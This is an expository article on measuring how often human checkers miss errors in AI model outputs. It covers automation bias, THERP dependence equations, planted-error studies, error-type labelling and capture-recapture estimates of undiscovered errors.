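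Individual physicians gave 1,680 pairs of diagnoses. They corrected 435 that had been wrong and changed none from right to wrong. This is weaker evidence against automation bias than it seems, because few of the physicians had an opportunity to be misled. Claude was wrong on only four cases, and most physicians were already wrong on those. At most 80 of the 808 initially correct diagnoses could have been followed by a wrong suggestion, and the real number may be much lower.

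The overall gain doesn't show that physicians are good at catching errors. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve simply by always following a more accurate AI. These physicians didn't always follow Claude. Copying it every time would have given them 90% accuracy, but the senior physicians rose from 59% to 83% and the intermediate ones from 42% to 69%. When Claude was right, they still gave a wrong diagnosis at least 269 times after seeing its answer.

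Overlap in solving therefore predicted which of the model's errors would remain, but this result is based on only four cases. The physicians did both rounds on the same day, so they may have remembered their first answers and been reluctant to change them. Their task was also to make a diagnosis, whereas a checker decides whether to flag one.

### Combining answers that nobody has seen

A wrong answer can't influence people who answer before seeing it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, collected separate answers from 145 people and five image classifiers on 4,800 noisy pictures. A statistical model then chose one answer for each pair, and could use each party's confidence to help select an answer when they differed. On the noisiest pictures, using both parties' confidence raised accuracy from 64% to 72%.

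Steyvers and colleagues asked when a person paired with a classifier would be more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. This is a harder test than beating one person or one classifier. The answer depends on how similar the person and the classifier are in accuracy and how strongly their judgements are correlated.

In their model, each person or classifier gives every label a noisy score that is higher on average for the right label. The correlation between a person's scores and a classifier's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. (These correlations are not κ values.) If the noise is equally large for everyone, a person and a classifier together do better than two people or two classifiers when the classifier's scores separate the right label from the wrong ones about 79% to 127% as well as the person's do. If the correlation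 between person and classifier were also 0.7, there would be no such range.

Independent answers are thus most valuable when errors overlap little, and a slightly less accurate partner can still help. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* applied the same approach to predictions by neuroscientists and language models. These results apply to a formula that combines separate answers, so they don't show how well a person would do after reading the machine's answer.

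### How nuclear safety analysts treat a second check

Safety at a nuclear power plant can depend on one person noticing another's mistake. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) give the example of a technician who tests a backup generator and forgets to put it back into service 1 time in 100. If an inspector misses the mistake 1 time in 10, it gets past both of them 1 time in 1,000. The handbook lists checkers' miss rates in a separate table, so analysts don't have to infer them from how well the checker could do the original job.

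Swain and Guttmann's method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence between tasks. An analyst chooses a level by judging how closely the tasks are related, for example in time and place. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the equations from the final 1983 handbook. Each equation gives the probability of failing the second task after the first has failed, where N is the probability of failing the second task if it were independent of the first.

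| Dependence | Equation | Copied share | Result if N is 2% | Result if N is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 5% | 7% | 19% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 14% | 16% | 27% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50% | 51% | 58% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every row has the form a + (1 − a)N. For example, the low-dependence row, (1 + 19N)/20, equals 0.05 + 0.95N. The copying model has the same form, with a as the copied share, so a equals κ if the two people are equally accurate.

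Under these equations, a very careful checker may add less safety than expected. Someone who fails only 2% of the time alone would fail 16% of the time under moderate dependence. Even a checker who never failed alone would still fail 14% of the time, so beyond a certain point, reducing the dependence helps more than finding a better checker.

If a checker never recognises an error on an item they couldn't solve, r is 0 and the formula for the miss rate becomes c + (1 − c)p. This is the THERP equation with c in place of N and p in place of a. In the adviser experiment, p was 12% to 34%, which is between THERP's values for low and high dependence. In the aneurysm study, p was 63% for inexperienced readers, which is above the value for high dependence.

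The estimated dependence varies with the error rate used as N. In the running example, the human fails 15% of all items but 48% of those the model fails. If this person also lets through 21% of the errors they could have caught, they miss 59% of the model's errors. The dependence is then 21% if N is 48%, but 52% if N is 15%, because the higher figure includes both the shared difficulty and the pull of the model's answer. An analyst who used 15% as N with a dependence of 21% would predict a miss rate of about 33%.

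Little evidence supports the values 5%, 14% and 50%. Yang and Park found no documented basis for them, although analysts have used them for over 40 years. Swain and Guttmann themselves wrote that actual data were the best way to assess dependence, and that much of their handbook relied on judgement.

The first estimates by Yang and Park come from students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, the dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. These figures don't show that THERP's values are too low, because every pair listed had at least one joint failure and none had more than two. One estimate of 50% came from a single joint failure after two failures of the first action. The same student performed both actions in a pair, so the results are weak evidence about one person checking another.

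THERP's equations can't describe a check that works better than independence would predict. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, discuss negative dependence, in which an error makes a later success more likely. An obvious mistake in a model's summary could do this by prompting the checker to go back to the original document.

### An experiment that would settle the question

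A direct test needs the same people to work first as solvers and then as checkers. Researchers could take a few hundred tasks with a model's real answers, including about 100 wrong ones, and split them into two sets matched for type of task and for difficulty, as measured by other people's failure rates. Half the participants would solve the first set without AI and later check the model's answers to the second. The other half would solve the second set and later check the first. Every task the model got wrong would then be solved by some participants and checked by others, but nobody would see the same task twice.

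Earlier studies of mammograms offer partial models. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, Dang, Chazard and colleagues (2022) had 12 radiologists read 314 examinations with and without AI, four weeks apart. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) left six weeks between readings without AI and later readings with it. The gaps were meant to let memories of the images fade. Matched sets would avoid the problem of remembered images, although a short break would still help with fatigue.

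The checkers should have their usual tools and time limits and mark each output as acceptable or wrong. Researchers also need to count how often checkers flag correct outputs, since a person who flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Solving first prevents participants from learning how the model tends to answer before they give their unaided answers. A smaller group could check first to show whether the order matters.

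For each model error, researchers would plot the share of solvers who failed the item against the share of checkers who missed the error. The formula can be rearranged as

miss rate = p + (1 − r − p)c

If r and p are similar across items, the points should lie near a straight line. A flat line would mean that failing to solve an item does not predict failing to catch the error. A line from 0% to 100% would mean that an employer could use the conditional error rate in place of the miss rate. If the line ran from 20% to 60%, checkers would miss 20% of the errors on items everyone can solve and 60% of those on items nobody can solve.

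The study would need many participants, because with only 20 solvers per item, each item's failure rate would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. This noise would make the line look flatter than it is. Researchers could reduce the problem by grouping items of similar difficulty, judged by the failure rates of people outside the study.

An extra group of checkers could answer each item before seeing the model's output, as in the adviser experiment. If p were lower in this group than among ordinary checkers, an employer could catch more errors by asking checkers to answer first, and could weigh that gain against the extra time.

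## Finding the error types that a human check misses most

A checker's overall miss rate averages over kinds of error, some of which can be much easier to notice than others. In 2004 Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, who had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average, to find them. They found 37% of the errors overall, but the share of people who found a particular error ranged from 2% to 58%. Anderson also ran 11 checking programs on the same spreadsheet. The table shows a few of the results, which come from *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010).

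| Planted error | People who found it | Programs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Variable left out | 58% | 18% |
| Formula covers the wrong range | 57% | 9% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Faulty lookup formula | 6% | 9% |

A checking program would help with numbers stored as text, but both checks would probably miss the faulty lookup formula. Someone who knew only the 37% figure might buy the program and feel safe. An employer who relies on people to check a model's work needs to know which of the model's errors those people are likely to miss. Finding these errors takes six steps.

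1. Define a small number of error types.
2. Have at least two people label the same errors separately, to see whether they agree on the types.
3. For each type, calculate how often people working alone fail on the items where the model made that kind of error. Shortlist the types with the highest rates.
4. Plant errors of each shortlisted type in realistic work.
5. Measure how many the checkers miss and how often they flag correct work.
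6. Rank the types by how much harm gets past the check.

### Defining the types

An error type should describe something a checker could see in the output. The document-search study sorted errors by how far the solver got before going wrong, which helps a developer who wants to improve the search. A checker sees only the finished answer, so a type like "gives a figure that isn't in the source" is more useful here than "never opened the right page".

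An employer might start by sorting errors in contract summaries into arithmetic slips, omissions and plausible false facts. Each type needs a written definition, an example and a rule for errors that also fit another type. Without that rule, if a summary gives the wrong renewal date, one labeller will call the error a false fact and another will call it an omission because the true date is missing.

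Rules for giving each error a single label can decide which type looks most common. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested twelve language models on maths problems in up to eleven languages and used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for several types of failure in their answers. In one type, "compositional collapse", a model noticed a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused it. Half of the wrong answers showed signs of more than one type, but each got a single label because the sorting program checked for the types in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Depending on that order, collapse made up between 26% and 76% of the wrong answers. Allowing several labels per error avoids this, although the counts then add up to more than the number of errors.

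### Agreeing that an answer is wrong but not why

Native speakers of the eleven languages then judged 179 of the models' answers. They and Claude almost always agreed on whether an answer was right, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. On whether a wrong answer was a case of collapse, kappa was only 0.09, which is barely better than chance. (This is Cohen's original kappa, which compares labels.)

People could apply the category fairly consistently, so vagueness was not the problem. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the 142 answers that the first had judged wrong. On the 121 answers for which both gave a definite label, kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.66.

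Most of the disagreement came from Claude's instructions, which defined collapse more broadly than the people's instructions did. Claude was also asked for evidence of every type in every answer, which may have encouraged it to find some. When Claude received the people's instructions word for word, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. An employer who uses a model to label errors should therefore give it the same instructions as the human labellers. The employer should also have at least two human labellers, because with only one, they can't tell whether a low kappa is due to the model or the category.

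Disagreement about labels can also expose faulty items. Claude reported collapse 1.8 times as often as the first group of people did, but only 1.2 times as often once Beesetty set aside one pair of problems. The Bengali and Chinese translations of those two problems left out the fact that some puppies had spots. The answer key still gave 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, so models that read it correctly were marked wrong. Claude labelled 27 of the 32 answers as collapse, while the two groups of people labelled only 4 and 8 that way. One reviewer noted, unprompted, that the text didn't mention the spots.

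If labellers disagree mostly in one direction, someone should read the items they disagree on before counting anything. An employer might find that a supposed type of model error comes from one badly scanned contract template.

### Overlap by type

Once the labels are reliable, researchers can calculate the unaided overlap between people and the model separately for each error type. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. They compared 88 stroke survivors who had aphasia, a language disorder, with LLaVA 1.6, a model that can describe pictures. They had damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights. The people and the model named the same 175 pictures. For each type of response, the researchers counted how often people and the model gave it for each picture, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets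 of counts across pictures.

| Response | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "chair" | 0.44 |
| No response | | 0.42 |
| Word related in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Non-word that sounds similar | "cag" | 0.35 |
| Word related in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Word related in sound | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Non-word that sounds different | "blorf" | 0.08 |

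Yang and colleagues had predicted the last two results, because the model produces text and never has to assemble speech sounds. The prediction fits less well with the non-words that sound similar, which also involve sound but did correlate. The difference between types is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the 95% intervals overlap, at 0.17 to 0.46 for words related in meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for words related in sound. A better test would put an interval around the difference, as when comparing two models.

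People and the model tended to find the same pictures hard, but leaving aside non-responses, their most common errors on a picture were never the same. An overall correlation would have shown the shared difficulty but not the difference in errors.

An employer can use the conditional error rate in the same way. Suppose people working alone fail on 12% of the items where the model's error was an arithmetic slip, 45% of those where it was an omission and 60% of those where it was a false claim. (For an omission, a person fails if their own summary leaves out the same term.) Omissions and false claims would go on the shortlist. A type with low overlap is worth adding too, because checkers also miss errors on items they could have solved.

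### Planting the errors

To plant an error, someone who knows the work takes an output that reviewers have confirmed to be correct and changes one thing. The error should resemble real model errors, and the checker must be able to detect it with the material available, because an undetectable error would inflate the miss rate. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in research papers and left evidence that contradicted each one elsewhere in the paper.

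Past errors are good test material, but the employer's records mostly contain errors that checkers caught. Reusing only those would make the check look better than it is. Errors that customers or auditors found later are more useful because a checker has already missed them.

Omissions are hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a doctor's note. In 44% of attempts, the edited note failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. If the fact is still there, a checker who passes the note may be right.

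Checkers should say what is wrong when they flag an output, since they may have flagged it for a reason other than the actual error. Alharbi counted an error as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. Their explanations also allow false alarms to be counted by type, such as "something may be missing" written on a complete summary.

### What human reviewers miss

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) is the planted-error study closest to everyday AI use. Twenty primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained inaccuracies or harmful omissions. According to a summary by epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to fix each faulty draft, and 35% to 45% sent it unedited. Another summary, PcMED Project's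 *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, gives an average miss rate of two thirds. Only one physician fixed all four drafts, yet 90% of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy.

We can't learn much about types of error from eighty readings of four errors, because so few errors may not represent their type. The study also has no unaided baseline, because the physicians didn't write their own replies to the same messages.

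Fox and colleagues tested only AI reviewers, but they collected the published figures for people reviewing medical text.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages (the study by Biro and colleagues) | Found about a quarter to a third of both factual errors and omissions |
| Clinicians reviewing text alongside its source | Found 50% of omissions |
| Twelve radiologists looking for missing words | Found 42% to 92%, with an average of 62% |
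| Two physicians judging whether clinical texts contained an error | Judged 81% and 69% of texts correctly |

The last result includes correct verdicts on texts without errors, so it isn't a detection rate. The radiologists had an easier task than most checkers, since they could spot a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

Research on proofreading, software and spreadsheets goes back much further. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that aren't words, but only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "love" for "live". Software inspectors find 40% to 60% of errors alone and 70% to 80% in groups. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that people found 60% of errors on average in nine spreadsheet experiments with over 1,000 participants. Detection approaches 90% only for typing and pointing slips in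 short formulas, and *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes the rates for logic errors and omissions as far lower.

Errors that look wrong on the page are therefore the easiest to catch. A plausible false fact in a fluent summary is more like "love" for "live", because nothing in the sentence looks odd.

The evidence on omissions is inconsistent. Spreadsheet researchers generally consider them among the hardest errors to find, yet the physicians found them about as often as other errors, and Anderson's participants found the left-out variable more often than any other error. Perhaps omissions are easier to notice when the reader already knows what should be there. For example, a lawyer may notice that a summary has no renewal date but not that it leaves out an unusual penalty clause. An employer would do better to measure how often its own checkers miss omissions than to assume a rate from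 another field.

Peer review allows a comparison between planted and natural errors. Reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received three papers, each with nine planted major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that they found an average of 2.6 errors per paper (29%). *Keep calm and carry on* reports averages of 2.6 to 3.0, depending on the paper (29% to 33%).

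*PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate without planting flaws. It pooled all the flaws that human and AI reviewers raised in 600 machine learning papers, and a model checked each flaw against the paper. On average, human reviews contained 31% of the critical flaws and 25% of the minor ones. The pool leaves out flaws that nobody raised, which makes these rates too high. But reviewers may notice flaws without mentioning them, so the rates could be too low as a measure of what people notice. The close match with the BMJ figures may therefore be partly luck.

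### Ranking the types

Suppose an employer has measured how often checkers miss each type of error in contract summaries, and has had experts audit a sample of summaries to see how often each type occurs. The costs in the table are relative to that of one arithmetic slip.

| | Arithmetic slips | Omissions | Plausible false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 outputs | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 70% | 90% |
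| Errors left after the check | 4 | 14 | 4.5 |
| Cost of each error | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Cost of the errors left | 4 | 70 | 225 |

False facts have the highest miss rate, but omissions leave three times as many errors in the finished work. Halving the miss rate for omissions would remove 7 more errors per 1,000 outputs, while halving it for false facts would remove about 2 more. False facts rank first again once severity is included. The overall miss rate of 35% is far from the rate for any of the three types.

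Raters often disagree about severity. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models graded the importance of the same facts with a kappa of only 0.18. Kappa was 0.66 with written criteria, although that comparison used different models and facts. In the peer-review study, Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues had experts and a model label flaws as critical or minor, and kappa was 0.35. They also report 100% agreement to within one grade, but this is uninformative because any two ratings on a two-grade scale are within one grade of each other.

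The ranking may not require exact estimates of harm. In the table, false facts do more total harm than omissions if each false fact is more than about 3.1 times as harmful as an omission (14 divided by 4.5). Managers who disagree about whether a false fact is 8 or 20 times as harmful would still agree to tackle false facts first.

The miss rates are uncertain too. If the employer planted 20 errors of each type, checkers missed 14 omissions (70%), with a 95% Wilson interval of 48% to 85%, and 18 false facts (90%), with an interval of 70% to 97%. These intervals overlap, so it's still unclear which type has the higher miss rate. The employer can be more confident that more omissions than false facts remain after the check, because the ranges are 10 to 17 omissions and 3 to 5 false facts if the audit's frequencies are right.

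For rare types, though, the frequency may be the least certain figure. If the audit covered 1,000 outputs and found 5 false facts, the true rate could be about 2 to 12 per 1,000. At a 90% miss rate, checkers would miss about 2 to 11 of these errors per 1,000 outputs. Auditing more outputs would then improve the ranking more than planting more false facts would. For omissions, planting 100 errors instead of 20 would narrow the interval for the miss rate to between 60% and 78% if checkers missed 70 of them.

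### When planted errors mislead

Planted errors can differ from natural ones in ways that greatly affect one kind of checker but barely affect another. In a 2001 study, four spreadsheet-checking programs found between 27% and 84% of 17 planted errors. Aurigemma and Panko instead used 97 errors that students had made by accident. Five testers each looked for useful flags from two programs, and the programs flagged errors in 5 of 970 possible cases.

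Most of the students' errors were planning mistakes, such as choosing the wrong formula, which leave nothing odd in the cell for a program to flag. People did about as well as in experiments with planted errors. They found 56% of all errors, with rates of 48% for planning mistakes and 69% for slips made while entering a formula. The studies are only loosely comparable, because they used different programs and Aurigemma and Panko tested only the automatic flags. Still, relying on the planted errors would have greatly overestimated how well the programs find errors.

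An AI reviewer's results can also change when it moves from test notes to real ones. One of the reviewers built by Fox and colleagues lists the facts in a consultation and then looks for each one in the note. It flagged 25% of test notes with a planted omission and 3% of those without one. On real notes from three commercial products, it flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which earlier reviewers had found no errors. Some of the flags in this last group may have been correct, because the real notes left out more facts than the test notes did.

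People who expect a test may check more carefully than usual. Alharbi found that AI reviewers caught 12% of planted errors under ordinary instructions and 22% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. If human checkers respond similarly when they expect a test, a miss rate measured during an announced test will be lower than their usual rate.

Planting too many errors can alert staff to the test. In the contract example, the model makes 65 errors per 1,000 outputs, so adding 60 planted errors to 1,000 outputs would almost double the error rate. Spreading them over 10,000 outputs would raise it only to 71 per 1,000. The employer can tell staff that occasional tests will take place without saying when. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the checkers miss before a customer relies on them.

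### Estimating the errors that nobody found

No one can plant a type of error they haven't thought of. Labellers should therefore have an "other" category, and someone should read what ends up in it. An employer can also use capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, to estimate how many errors remain undiscovered. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

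With errors, two checkers take the place of the two catches. Suppose they review the same work separately and find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common. The first checker found 18 of the second checker's 24 errors, or 75%. If the first checker also found 75% of all the errors, the total is 30 / 0.75, or 40. The usual formula gives the same result:

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the checkers found 36 different errors, so about 4 should remain. Aurigemma and Panko recommend using several independent inspectors to make this kind of estimate for each type of error.

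The estimate assumes that the checkers' misses are independent, and it will be too low if they share blind spots. Suppose the work contains 60 errors. The first checker finds 75% of 40 ordinary errors and the second finds 60% of them, but neither can see the other 20. They will again find about 30 and 24, with 18 in common, and the estimate will still be 40. But 24 errors will be left, not the 4 that the estimate implies. Less extreme differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low, for the same reason that they make programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

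Checkers with different strengths can push the estimate the other way. If one looks mainly at figures and the other at legal terms, they will find few errors in common, and the formula will overestimate the total. This may happen with peer reviewers. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues found that 84% of the flaws human reviewers raised were each raised by only one reviewer. This suggests that many flaws remain undiscovered, but some of the lack of overlap may reflect what each reviewer cares about.

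Planted errors provide a second estimate. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed planting errors in software and assuming that testers find the same share of the natural errors as of the planted ones. Aurigemma and Panko cite evidence that this works for errors that are easy to find but not for difficult ones, probably because people tend to plant simple errors.

Comparing the two estimates can reveal a problem with either. Say a checker finds 6 of 20 planted omissions and 9 natural ones. If the checker finds natural omissions at the same 30% rate, there should be about 30 of them. If a comparison with a second checker suggests that the rate is 75%, there should be only 12. Either the planted omissions were unusually hard to find, or both checkers are missing the same natural ones. To find out which, the employer could have someone check a sample of the contracts clause by clause for important terms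 missing from the summaries.
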